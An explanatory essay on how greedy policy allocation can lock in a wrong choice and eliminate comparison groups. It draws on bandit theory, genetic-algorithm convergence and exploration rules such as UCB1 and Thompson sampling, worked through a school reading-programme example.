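# Premature Convergence in Policy Learning and the Loss of Comparison Groups

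## Why learning about a policy needs communities that do without it

Premature convergence in policy learning happens when an allocator (whoever or whatever assigns policies to communities) settles on one policy before the evidence can show whether it is the best. The allocator can be a government, an AI system, or the combined choices of many communities. If every community ends up under the same policy, none are left under the alternatives to provide a comparison that could reveal a mistake.

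Suppose twenty of a country's forty school districts adopt a new reading programme, and a year later their average test score has risen from 60 to 65. In the twenty districts that kept the old programme, the average rose from 60 to 64. Something else, perhaps an easier test, raised scores everywhere, so the best estimate of the programme's effect is 5 − 4 = 1 point. If the other districts had gained 7 points, the same 5-point gain would have suggested that the programme did harm.

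The districts on the old programme are a comparison group, meaning communities that live under a different policy at the same time and whose outcomes indicate what would have happened to the adopters without the new one. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally for American state laws. Each state has two potential outcomes in each year, Y¹ with the policy and Y⁰ without it, and the policy's effect is Y¹ − Y⁰. Only one of the two happens, so the comparison group is used to estimate the missing Y⁰ for the adopters.

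Sometimes there is no comparison group, for instance because a federal policy takes effect in every state at once. Evaluators then have to rely on an interrupted time series, in which they project the old trend forward and attribute any departure from it to the policy. That would work in the reading case if scores had been climbing 4 points a year for a decade, but it would fail if the 4 points came from something else that arrived in the same year as the programme, because the old trend would not reflect it.

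Using a comparison group also requires assuming that, without the programme, both sets of districts would have gained the same 4 points. No data can confirm this, because nobody observes how the adopters would have done without the programme. Adopters are also rarely chosen at random. Stone and colleagues point out that states with high overdose rates may be more likely to pass laws against overdose deaths. The 1-point estimate is therefore less certain than it looks, but the 5-point gain measures the programme's effect only if scores would otherwise have stayed the same.

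The estimate also covers only a single year. If the ministry now moves the remaining twenty districts to the new programme because it is estimated to be 1 point better, there will be no comparison group for a second estimate. To keep measuring, the ministry would have to leave some districts on the programme that looks worse. As far as anyone can tell, the pupils there would give up a point a year for knowledge that mostly benefits others. A good deal of mathematical work addresses when it is reasonable to ask this of them.

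### The bandit problem

Multi-armed bandit problems take their name from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines that look identical but pay out differently, and playing one reveals nothing about the others. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which an algorithm has K possible actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and collects a reward drawn at random from that arm's distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the algorithm. The original application was in medicine, to learn which drug works while harming as few patients as possible, and choosing among policies can be modelled the same way.

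| Bandit problem | Policy | Reading example |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | One policy that a community can have | The old or the new programme |
| Pull | One community under one policy for one period | One district for one school year |
| Reward | The measured outcome of that assignment | The district's test result |
| Initial samples | Early pilots | The first districts to try each programme |
| Horizon | Future assignments over which a lesson can still be used | Forty districts over ten years, or 400 |

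Learning about a policy is hard because the allocator sees only the outcome of the policy it chose. Slivkins contrasts this with an investor who buys one stock in the morning and can still look up in the evening how all the others did. A ministry cannot look up how a district on the old programme would have done on the new one.

An allocator exploits when it chooses what looks best now, and explores when it chooses something else in order to learn about it. Greedy allocation only exploits, always choosing the option with the best record so far. This can go wrong after just two observations. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) recalls the classic example, which carries over easily to the districts. Suppose a school year counts as 1 if the district meets its reading target and 0 if it misses. The new programme succeeds 60% of the time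 and the old one 50%, and each gets a single pilot. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the new programme's pilot fails while the old one's succeeds. A greedy allocator then picks the old programme every year, because that programme's average will fall towards 0.5 but can never reach 0, while the new programme's average stays at 0 because it is never tried again. Larger pilots make this particular failure rare, but there are proofs that greedy allocation remains unsafe with many more samples.

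If a pilot makes a policy look better than it is, the allocator uses the policy more, and the extra data bring the estimate back down to the truth. But if a pilot makes a good policy look bad, the allocator stops using it, so no new data correct the error. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) note in a footnote to *Bandit Social Learning* that if people choose an arm (here, a policy) infinitely often, their estimate of it converges to the true mean, and otherwise they eventually stop receiving new information about it.

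The usual measure of the damage is regret, the total outcome lost by not having used the truly best option from the start. For two arms with mean rewards μ₁ and μ₂ over T rounds, Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, writes it as

R(T) = T · max(μ₁, μ₂) − E[total reward].

With T = 400, an allocator stuck on the old programme throughout can expect to lose 400 × 0.1 = 40 met targets. One that first gives each programme 40 school years, and then picks the right one, loses 40 × 0.1 = 4. With a gap this small, 40 trials of each will still favour the wrong programme a little under one time in five. Whether the comparison is worth losing those 4 targets depends on the horizon. Here, 320 assignments remain that can benefit from the result. If the ministry meant to scrap both programmes next year, there would be no later assignments to make up the loss. The definition in *A Survey of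 Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) allows for a known or an unknown horizon, and for most laws it is unknown.

### Convergence in evolving populations

The phrase "premature convergence" comes from evolutionary computation, where programmers solve design problems by breeding solutions. *An Overview of Genetic Algorithms* (Beasley, Bull and Martin, 1993) describes the standard method. A program starts with a population of random designs, say for a bridge, each represented by a string of values called genes. It scores each design's fitness, perhaps by its ratio of strength to weight, and lets the fitter designs reproduce more often. It creates offspring by cutting two strings at the same point and swapping the tails (crossover), then randomly altering a few genes, typically about one in a thousand (mutation). Over many generations the designs grow more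 alike.

A genetic algorithm's population is meant to become alike, provided it converges on the best design. Under the usual test, from De Jong's 1975 dissertation *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*, a gene has converged when 95% of the population share the same value for it, and the population has converged when all its genes have. Convergence is premature when a few designs that are much fitter than the rest, but not the best possible, fill the population with their genes early on. After that, as Beasley and colleagues explain, crossover between near-identical designs produces little that is new, and mutation alone amounts to a slow random search. The term is still used in this sense. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) attributes premature convergence to "a loss of all other genes from the population".

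De Jong's threshold would give governments a rather late warning. In a federation of fifty states, it is reached when 48 share a policy, which leaves only two for comparison.

A population can converge even when all designs score the same. Beasley and colleagues describe how, through genetic drift, chance can make one gene value more and more common until every member of a finite population has it. Crossover cannot then bring back the other values, because no design carries them. By the same reasoning, a policy's presence in every community is weak evidence that it outperformed the alternatives.

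De Jong also distinguishes off-line from on-line performance. Off-line performance counts only the trials that improve on earlier ones, which suits an engineer who can test bridges on a computer and discard the bad designs. On-line performance counts every trial, because each one runs on the system in use. Policy trials are on-line because people live through the bad ones, so regret, the running total of losses, is the natural measure for them.

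### Two ways to lose the comparison group

A central allocator can end the comparison quickly by reading the year-one results and ordering all forty districts onto the policy. The comparison group then ceases to exist on a known date. An AI system that gives each district whatever its current estimates favour can also eliminate the comparison group, without anyone having decided to do so.

The slower way needs nobody in charge. Districts read one another's results and copy the apparent winner, or families move to where the winner is. Slivkins gives a simple example of copying, shown here with invented numbers. Every district expects programme A to raise scores by 3 points and programme B by 2, and a single trial of either would reveal its exact value. The first district tries A and gains 2.5. Since 2.5 beats the 2 points expected of B, the second district also picks A, and so does every district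 after it. B might be worth 6 points, but no district finds out. Each district's choice is reasonable, because a district that tried B would expect a smaller gain for itself, while all the others would benefit from what it learned.

Short-sighted communities with access to the same results collectively behave exactly like one greedy allocator, and Banihashem and colleagues use this equivalence to study both at once. In their 2026 model, decision-makers who get several turns, as an elected mayor with a four-year term might, experiment a little for their own benefit, but the group can still settle on the worse option.

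When districts adopt a programme one by one, evaluators can compare those that have adopted it with those that have not, as they often do with state laws. Each adoption shrinks the comparison group, and the last leaves none. Migration is worse in one respect, because it can bias a comparison group before emptying it. If the families who leave the old programme's districts are the ones who care most about reading, average scores there will fall for reasons unrelated to the programme, and those districts will no longer show what would have happened without the new one.

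They also differ in who could do something about it. A central allocator can write exploration into its own rule. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines what happens when one algorithm makes all the decisions of a given kind. Hedden and Raghavan grant that such an algorithm could explore plenty, but doubt that exploring would suit its users, since nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse in order to inform future buyers.

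### A wrong choice and a lost check

A government that moves everyone onto one policy may have picked the wrong one. Whether or not it did, it has also given up the means of finding out, because no communities without the policy remain for comparison.

If the new programme in the forty districts really is 1 point better, no pupil is worse off when the ministry moves everyone to it. But scores might still fall by 3 points across the country three years later. Perhaps the programme worked only while it was new and the teachers were keen. Perhaps the test got harder, and pupils on the old programme would also have dropped 3 points, or even 6. If ten districts were still on the old programme, the ministry could compare the two groups' scores as in year one, which would do much to settle the question. Without those districts, the ministry would be guessing, and might drop a good programme or keep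 one that has stopped working.

Conversely, a ministry might put thirty-six districts on the worse programme and leave four on the better one. This wrong choice does some harm every year, but the four districts keep providing evidence against it, though slowly because there are so few of them.

Regret measures only the loss from choosing a worse arm, so an allocator that lands on the best arm by luck and never tries another adds no further regret, however little it knows. Hedden and Raghavan therefore use a second measure alongside regret in their simulations of hiring, where candidates are the arms. They count the candidates whom an impartial observer would still misplace after seeing all the data that any firm collected. When simulated firms pooled their starting information in one shared algorithm, they had much lower regret than firms working from separate information, but the observer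 misplaced about as many candidates. This observer only looks back over a finished run, however. A comparison group is more valuable than a good archive because researchers can use it to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the choice was made.

### What the bandit picture assumes

Applying bandit results to policy requires several assumptions. The first is that communities are separate units, so one district's programme does not change another's scores. Such spillovers are called interference. Stone and colleagues list their absence among the standard assumptions of policy evaluation, and are particularly concerned about spillovers between neighbouring states.

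The reward also has to measure the actual goal. If the goal is for children to read well but the allocator records test scores, it will, at best, find the programme with the highest test scores. The computer scientist John Holland argued, by analogy with a many-armed bandit, that genetic algorithms balance exploration and exploitation optimally. As Beasley and colleagues note, his argument likewise assumes that the fitness score accurately reflects how useful a solution is.

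Finally, effects have to be stable. The basic bandit problem assumes that each arm always keeps the same reward distribution. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) describes this assumption as often violated in practice. If nothing changes, a result from ten years ago is as good as one from today. The allocator can then compare this year's districts with old records, and losing the comparison group does no harm once the choice is right. The reading case doesn't fit this model, because something raised scores by 4 points under both programmes, and only districts on the old programme in that same year could reveal it.

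## Proofs that always choosing the apparent best can lock in a mistake

Greedy allocation can settle on the wrong policy even if effects never change, districts do not influence one another and the test measures exactly what it should. Banihashem and colleagues recount that researchers had known this for decades from a few special cases and believed it held much more widely, but general proofs are recent. The smallest case shows most of the mechanism.

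### One pilot each

In the earlier reading example, the new programme has a success rate of 60% and the old one 50%, and each gets one pilot year. The ministry then always chooses the programme with the higher average so far, and tosses a coin when the averages are equal.

| New pilot | Old pilot | Probability | What greedy allocation then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Uses the new programme for good |
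| Fails | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Uses the old programme for good |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Tosses coins until one programme succeeds, then keeps that one for good |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | May switch several times before it settles |

The second row is the failure described earlier, in which the new programme's average stays at 0 because nobody tries it again. Its 0.20 is only a lower bound on the risk, because the old programme can also get locked in under the last two rows. When both pilots fail, the chance in any one year that the coin picks the old programme and it succeeds is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the new one. The old programme therefore succeeds first in 0.25/0.55, or about 45%, of such cases, which adds 0.09 to the risk and brings it to 0.29. When both pilots succeed, the new programme can still lose its place after a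 run of bad years, which adds a little more.

Hedden and Raghavan prove that greedy allocation between two unequal arms must eventually stop switching, so the ministry cannot correct such a mistake by switching back and forth indefinitely. If it never stopped, it would try both arms without limit, and both averages would approach their true values. The worse arm would then fall behind permanently, so the switching would stop. They also prove that the dropped arm's final average must lie below the true mean of the arm that stays in use. The ministry can therefore get stuck on the old programme only if the new one's average has frozen below 0.5. If it has frozen at 0.55, the old programme's average will eventually dip below that figure, and the ministry will try the new programme again.

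Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, split the regret of greedy rules into a temporary part from trying things out and a part from lock-in. The lock-in part equals the number of rounds times the gap between the arms times the probability of lock-in. For 400 school years that is at least 400 × 0.1 × 0.29, or about 12 missed targets, and for 4,000 school years at least 116. Bandit theorists treat such linear growth in regret as the basic sign of failure, since the regret of good algorithms grows only logarithmically with time. Over a short horizon, though, a greedy rule can still do as well as the alternatives.

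Losses also vary widely around the average. A ministry that gets stuck early loses about 40 targets in 400 school years, while one that settles early on the new programme loses almost none. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives a more extreme case, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy allocation makes no further mistakes after the first two trials with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but it stays on the worse option permanently with probability at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

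### Why larger pilots help slowly

Running more pilots would not rule out this mistake. If the ministry ran 40 of each programme, the chance that every pilot of the new one failed would be 0.4⁴⁰, which is less than one in a quadrillion. But the ministry could still wrongly reject the new programme after a mediocre run, even if some of its pilots succeeded.

The 2023 theorem of Banihashem and colleagues covers this case. There are two arms with fixed success rates μ₁ and μ₂, and the gap is Δ = μ₁ − μ₂ > 0. Everyone can see N₀ initial results for each arm. Decision-makers then arrive one at a time, look at the full record, choose the arm with the higher average and add their own result to the record. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that nobody ever chooses the better arm again:

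P(failure) ≥ (C/√N₀) · e^(−C′·N₀·Δ²).

C and C′ are positive constants that depend on how far the success rates stay from 0 and 1. When Δ is smaller than about 1/√N₀, the exponential factor has little effect and the bound is of order 1/√N₀. The typical chance error in an average of N₀ results is also this size, so the pilots can't reliably detect such a small gap. In this range, a ministry that runs four times as many pilots only halves the guaranteed risk.

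The proof combines two chance events that together keep the worse programme ahead at every comparison. First, the better programme's pilots average slightly less than the worse programme's true rate. If the gap between the two true rates is within the pilots' chance error, the probability of this does not shrink as the pilots grow. Second, the worse programme's running average never drops more than about 1/√N₀ below its true rate, however long it stays in use. This has probability at least proportional to 1/√N₀. The two events are independent because they concern different programmes' results, so their probabilities multiply.

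Under a rough normal approximation, the ministry has about a 3% chance of never returning to the new reading programme after 40 pilots of each programme. With 160 pilots of each, the chance falls to about 0.1%, but it would still be about 3% if the gap were 5 percentage points instead of 10. The ministry does not know the gap in advance, so it cannot tell whether it has run enough pilots. These figures also suggest that the theorem's bound is cautious, since at 3% the risk has not fallen at all. One reason is that the proof requires the worse programme's average to stay high from its first result, whereas the ministry only starts comparing after the pilots.

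Large pilots therefore leave mainly the risk of small mistakes. With a gap of 5 points, choosing the worse curriculum means one more missed target in every twenty school years. That matters little to a ministry that will revise the curriculum soon, but a good deal to one that will keep its choice for decades.

A ministry cannot calculate its own risk from the theorem, because the proof gives no values for C and C′. To test whether the failures occur in practice, Banihashem and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, with success rates of 0.55 against 0.45 and 0.51 against 0.49. They found substantial failure rates over 1,000 rounds. They also extended the theorem to more than two arms. If one policy is best and several others are slightly worse, the minimum risk the theorem guarantees rises with the number of worse policies, because only one of them has to perform well for the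 failure to occur.

One of their results gives a bound with no unspecified constants. Suppose officials run no pilots and rely on initial beliefs, expecting programme A to meet the target 70% of the time and programme B 50%. They always choose the programme they currently expect to do better, and their initial beliefs correctly describe how likely each possible pair of success rates is. Then the probability that B is never tried is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

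The proof tracks A's expected lead over B, which starts at 0.2. Officials who update consistently cannot predict which way they will change their minds, so the lead's average over all possible futures stays at 0.2. Officials try B only once the lead has fallen to zero or below, so the futures where they never try B must bring the average up to 0.2. Because the lead cannot exceed 1, those futures must have a combined probability of at least 0.2. If the two success rates are unrelated, B is as likely to be excellent in those futures as in any other.

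### Caution and optimism

A ministry might hope to protect itself by being careful with thin evidence. Banihashem and colleagues model this with a margin of √(η/n) around each policy's average result, where n is the number of results and η sets the width. Pessimists judge each policy by its average minus the margin, and optimists by the average plus the margin.

Pessimism doesn't prevent lock-in. A dropped policy has few results, so its margin and the resulting deduction stay large, while the deduction for the policy in use shrinks with every new result. As long as the pilots are large enough relative to η, the proven lower bound on the probability of failure is of the same order for pessimists as for greedy allocation, 1/√N₀ when the gap is small. A minister who insists on proven methods will tend to favour the method with the longer record, which is longer partly because earlier ministers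 also insisted on proven methods.

Optimism helps because it favours the policy with fewer results. With 40 pilots and η = 1, the new reading programme gets a bonus of √(1/40), or about 0.16, while the old programme's bonus shrinks towards zero as its results accumulate. The ministry can now get stuck on the old programme for good only if the new one has averaged below about 0.34, instead of below 0.5. That is much less likely, but it can happen, and the bonus then stays at 0.16 because the new programme produces no more results.

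In general, the guaranteed failure probability falls exponentially as η increases but stays above zero, so regret is still linear. A matching upper bound for optimists shows that this exponential rate is the best that can be proved. Regret stays linear unless η grows with the logarithm of the horizon, as it does in the standard algorithm UCB1. However, even a small share of optimists among the decision-makers reduces the loss considerably.

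### Decoys

So far, the ministry could learn nothing about one policy from the results of another. But real policies are often related. For example, results from four and six weekly hours of reading lessons should help a ministry predict the results of eight. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when knowing how policies are related is enough to keep greedy allocation from locking in a mistake.

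In their model, the allocator has a finite list of candidate descriptions of the world, one of which is true. Each candidate gives the average result of every policy. After each result, the greedy allocator finds the candidate that best fits the whole record and chooses the best policy under that candidate. A worse policy is self-identifiable if its true average result is enough, given the list, to show that it is not the best. Formally, if f* is the true description, a worse policy a is self-identifiable when it is not the best under any candidate f with f(a) = f*(a).

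If some worse policy lacks this property, the list contains a decoy, a false description that correctly predicts that policy's results and implies that the policy is the best. Suppose a ministry is choosing the number of weekly reading lessons and has narrowed the possibilities to two.

| Weekly hours | Districts meeting the target (true) | Districts meeting the target (decoy) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
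| 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 70% | 55% |

Under the decoy, six hours is best, perhaps because officials think tired children stop learning. If the eight-hour pilot's result is below 62.5%, the decoy fits better and the ministry orders six hours everywhere. If chance moves that result with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this happens about 23% of the time. About 60% of districts then meet the target every year, as the decoy predicts. The ministry could collect perfect data on six hours for a century without learning that eight would be better.

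The danger would disappear if the decoy predicted 65% for six hours, because a steady 60% would eventually contradict it, and the ministry would switch to the true description and to eight hours. Knowing the sum of two policies' success rates would also remove the danger. If the ministry knew that the two reading programmes' rates added up to 1.1, it could work out the new one's 0.6 by watching the old one settle at 0.5. But nobody knows the sum for the reading programmes, and the old one's 0.5 also fits a world in which the new one achieves only 0.3, which is the decoy in the original example.

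Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy allocation has only logarithmic regret if every worse policy is self-identifiable. If there is a decoy, and each policy starts with one result, the allocator has a positive probability of forever choosing the policy that is best under the decoy. The proof again uses two independent events, each with positive probability. In one, the first results for all the other policies are close to the decoy's predictions. In the other, the average for the chosen policy stays close to its true value from then on. If both events occur, the allocator never switches to another policy.

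The proofs also show that when greedy allocation succeeds, its success owes little to the algorithm itself. If every worse policy is self-identifiable, any algorithm will have low regret as long as it avoids policies that it has already measured accurately enough to know they are inferior. Decoys exist for almost all problems in which the only knowledge is that similar policies have similar results, and for almost all in which each feature of a policy adds proportionally to the result. Greedy allocation is more likely to succeed when communities differ enough from one another and the effects follow a simple formula.

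The condition establishes exactly when lock-in can happen, but gives little idea of how often it does. The probability of lock-in that the theorem guarantees shrinks exponentially as the number of policies grows or as the differences between the candidate descriptions get smaller, and Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that it could be quite low. The 23% above comes from an invented example with only two candidates and one noisy pilot. In practice, a ministry can use the theorem by asking, before it closes the last pilot, whether there is a believable account of the world in which the current policy is best and which only results from another policy could refute.

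### Governments that explore for themselves

In the 2026 model of Banihashem and colleagues, decision-makers experiment a little for their own benefit. Each has m consecutive rounds and follows the best possible plan for them, given the full record so far. The decision-maker may care about the total over those rounds, the best single round or the worst one. Using an arm has a small cost, and skipping a round is allowed. For every fixed m, the better arm still has a positive probability of being tried only a handful of times and then never again, which again makes expected regret linear.

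Suppose a town's mayors serve four-year terms, and the new reading programme has failed in all four years in which the town tried it. If officials considered every success rate equally likely before any trials, the standard updating formula, (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), now gives an expected success rate of 1/6. Even if the next mayor tried the programme for three years and it succeeded every time, the estimate would rise only to 4/9, which is still below the old programme's 0.5. After a fourth success, the mayor's term would be over. The mayor therefore has nothing to gain from trying the new programme, and neither does the next one, who inherits the same record. If the new programme's true success rate is 0.6, it is better than the old one, but it still has a 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, chance of failing four times in a row.

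The proof uses this comparison to show that no decision-maker will start a term with an arm that would still look worse after m − 1 further successes, and that with positive probability the better arm falls into this state and stays there. A longer term makes the state harder to reach, and the proof's lower bound on the probability of failure falls exponentially with m. How the actual probability changes is an open question, so the theorem does not show how much a country would gain from six-year terms.

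The theorem has exceptions. One arises in a version of the model with no costs and no skipping, when mayors care only about having one good year. A mayor who succeeds in the first year is then indifferent about the rest of the term. If indifferent mayors choose at random, both programmes keep getting trials and the town eventually learns which is better. Real mayors also have motives that the model omits. A newly elected mayor may scrap a programme because a rival introduced it, which is a poor reason to experiment but does produce new results. The theorem applies best to governments that read the same evidence, want the same outcomes and choose the programme that looks best on the record, which is roughly what advocates of evidence-based policy ask them to do.

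### Looking ahead without a final term

An allocator with no final term has more reason to experiment, but economists have known since the 1970s that it may still lock in a mistake. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a shop's possible prices as arms. The shopkeeper does not know how demand depends on price, and plans optimally over an endless future, giving later profits less weight than earlier ones. Even so, the shopkeeper may settle on the wrong price and never find out, which economists call incomplete learning. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts McLennan's later finding that this can happen even if the seller may choose any price in a continuous range.

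Discounting explains why a rational seller would stop trying other prices. If each year counts for 95% of the year before, an extra 1 in profit every year for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 today. Suppose a seller thinks another price has a 2% chance of bringing this gain, and that a one-year trial would settle the question but cost 1 in lost profit. The expected gain is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which is less than the cost, so the seller is right, given these beliefs, to leave the price alone. In 2% of such cases, though, the seller gives up the extra profit for good. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) stresses that the result depends on discounting, and cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that the corresponding rule without discounting learns completely.

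A recent extension suggests that the problem is more general. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study a decision-maker who adjusts a price, an advertising budget or an interest rate, and who knows that the outcome changes linearly with that action but doesn't know the slope. Under their regularity conditions and for any discount factor below one, the optimal plan ends with a wrong estimate of the slope with probability one. Once beliefs are fairly firm, small experiments reduce the payoff only slightly but also teach little of value, so the decision-maker varies the action less and less and stops learning before the estimate is right. The final belief correctly predicts the outcome of the action in use, even though the estimated slope is wrong. Kaji and colleagues add that their conclusion covers only decision-makers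 who learn from their own choices, and that outside data or mandated experiments could change it.

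## How much continued testing is worth its cost

As long as effects stay the same, an allocator that never stops testing every policy cannot settle permanently on the wrong one. In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed a simple way to do this with two options. As the National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024) recounts, the allocator uses whichever option has the better average, except at times fixed in advance, when it uses the one with fewer trials. This is forced exploration, a rule that guarantees every option further trials whatever its record. A ministry might force a trial at every assignment whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9 and so on), which makes 100 forced trials in the first 10,000 assignments. Since the forced trials never end, both averages approach their true values. The trials also become rarer over time, so the average outcome approaches that of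 the better programme.

The perfect squares are an arbitrary choice. Each trial of the worse reading programme means 0.1 fewer targets met on average, so a ministry would like to run as few of these trials as it safely can.

### The least testing that is safe

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out the minimum for long horizons. If the worse policy succeeds with probability p and the better one with probability q, then over T assignments the expected number of trials of the worse one must be at least about

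ln T / I(p, q), where I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

I(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how strongly an average trial of the worse policy counts against the possibility that its success rate is really q. For the old reading programme's 0.5 and the new one's 0.6, it is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

A ministry with 10,000 assignments must therefore give about ln(10,000)/0.0204 ≈ 451 of them to the old programme, which means about 45 fewer targets met. If the new programme's success rate were only 55%, the minimum would rise to about 1,830 assignments, and the total shortfall would double even though the average shortfall per assignment would halve.

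The logarithm comes from comparing two possible worlds, one where the old programme succeeds 50% of the time and one where it succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time and is the better programme. After m trials, a record typical of the first world occurs in the second with a probability of about e^(−0.0204m). A ministry that drops the old programme after such a record will sometimes drop it in the second world, and then use the wrong programme for nearly all T assignments. To keep that expected loss small, the ministry needs this probability to be about 1/T, which takes m = ln T/0.0204 trials.

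The bound applies only to rules that do well whatever the true success rates are. A ministry that always chose the new programme would lose nothing in this example, but would lose 1,000 targets if the rates were reversed.

The bound is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as T grows without limit.

| Assignments (T) | ln T / 0.0204 | Share of all assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 294 | 73% |
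| 10,000 | 451 | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 564 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 677 | 0.07% |

The first row cannot be a true minimum, because a ministry that tossed a coin for every assignment would use the old programme only 200 times. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, showed that regret passes through three phases. It first grows almost in proportion to time, because there is too little data to tell the arms apart, then goes through a transition, and finally grows logarithmically. They warn that many applications may never reach the last phase, especially with many arms, and that some algorithms' regret stays well below the supposed lower bound on any horizon that an experiment could cover. A ministry should therefore treat the 451 as a guide to the scale of testing rather than a quota.

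The shrinking share in the last column matters more for comparison groups. A country with 1,000 communities makes 10,000 assignments in ten years. By then, only about one in 204 assignments under the formula is a trial of the worse policy, or about five communities a year and falling. An allocator that minimises regret in a stable world will therefore keep shrinking its comparison group.

### Three rules for choosing what to test

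Nobody can apply the formula directly, because it depends on the success rates the ministry is trying to learn. Practical rules have to use the results recorded so far.

Under the simplest rule, the ministry picks a programme at random for a fixed share of assignments, say 10%, and gives the rest to the leading programme. With two programmes, half of the random picks go to the leader, so about 5% of all assignments go to the other programme. Over 10,000 assignments that is 500, close to the 451 above, but over a million it is 50,000, compared with 677. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that a constant random share makes regret grow linearly. They instead shrink the share in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of the current assignment. To set the rate, the ministry has to know in advance roughly how small the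 gap between the programmes could be. For a gap of 0.1, their guarantee requires about 1,000 purely random assignments before the share starts to fall. In their simulations, this rule was nearly always the best when well tuned, but its performance deteriorated quickly when it was not.

Random testing also uses trials on policies that have no real chance of being best. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in 2 of 5. Assigning a fixed share of trials at random tests the second and third equally often, even though the third might well be better than the first and the second almost certainly isn't.

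Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods favour policies whose results are still uncertain. UCB1, the version by Auer and colleagues, scores each policy by adding a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to its average result, where t is the total number of trials so far and n is the number for that policy. It then chooses the policy with the highest score. If one policy has averaged 0.60 over 900 trials and another 0.40 over 100, their scores are about 0.72 and 0.77, so UCB1 tries the second policy next.

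| Average | Trials | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 900 | √(13.8/900) ≈ 0.124 | 0.724 |
| 0.40 | 100 | √(13.8/100) ≈ 0.372 | 0.772 |

The ministry therefore tries the second programme, although its record is much worse. If its average stays at 0.40, about 32 more trials bring its score below the first programme's. The ministry then stops trying it for a while, but ln t keeps growing, so the second programme's bonus slowly rises until it gets another trial. This is how UCB1 avoids the lock-in that affects optimistic methods with a fixed bonus. But its guarantee is loose. For a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 assignments, Auer and colleagues prove only that the worse programme gets no more than about 7,400 trials, which is about sixteen times the Lai–Robbins figure.

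Thompson sampling, designed in 1933 for clinical trials, chooses each policy with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best. The allocator keeps a probability distribution over each policy's possible success rates. It draws one rate at random from each distribution, uses the policy with the highest draw, and updates that policy's distribution with the result. In the three-option example, Russo and colleagues calculate that the first option is chosen with probability 0.82, the second with probability close to 0, and the third with probability 0.18. The 0.18 is the chance that the third option is the best, given two successes in five trials and no other information.

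These rules were designed for one decision at a time, but a ministry assigns forty districts at once and waits a year for results. UCB1's scores would not change during that year, so it would assign all forty districts to the same programme, and perhaps all forty to the other one a few years later. The ministry would keep learning about both programmes but would never compare them in the same year. With Thompson sampling, it could make a separate draw for each district, which in the example would put about 33 districts on the first option and 7 on the third. The ministry would then have a usable comparison group for as long as the uncertainty lasts.

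### Short horizons

For short horizons, Zhou and colleagues use their split of regret into a lock-in part and a temporary part to design rules that explore very little. Each policy's score is (successes + α)/(trials + β), and the allocator always chooses the highest score. α and β work like imaginary early results. With α = β = 5, a programme whose only pilot failed scores 5/6 (about 0.83) instead of 0. Its score would fall to 0.5 if its first five trials all failed, which has a 1% chance of happening to a programme with a 60% success rate.

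More generous imaginary results make lock-in less likely, but the ministry then takes longer to drop a bad programme. In the reading example, Zhou and colleagues' approximate formulas depend on the margin α − 0.6β. Each extra unit of margin multiplies the lock-in probability by about 0.43 and adds one missed target to the bound on the temporary part. The reduction in lock-in probability matters more over a long horizon, because each lock-in then leads to more missed targets.

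When the horizon is short enough, the best margin is zero and plain greedy allocation minimises the bound. For two policies, the threshold is q(1 − q)/gap² assignments, where q is the better policy's success rate. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.24/0.01 = 24 assignments, which forty districts reach in their first year. With rates of 0.60 and 0.59, it is 2,400 assignments, which would take them sixty years. The case for greedy allocation is therefore reasonable when the policies are nearly equal, but weak when choosing the worse one would be a substantial mistake.

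Their simulations also support this. The table gives the average regret over 100 two-armed problems, with success rates they drew uniformly at random between 1% and 99%.

| Rule | 1,200 rounds | 3,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with imaginary results, tuned to the horizon | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 32.6 |
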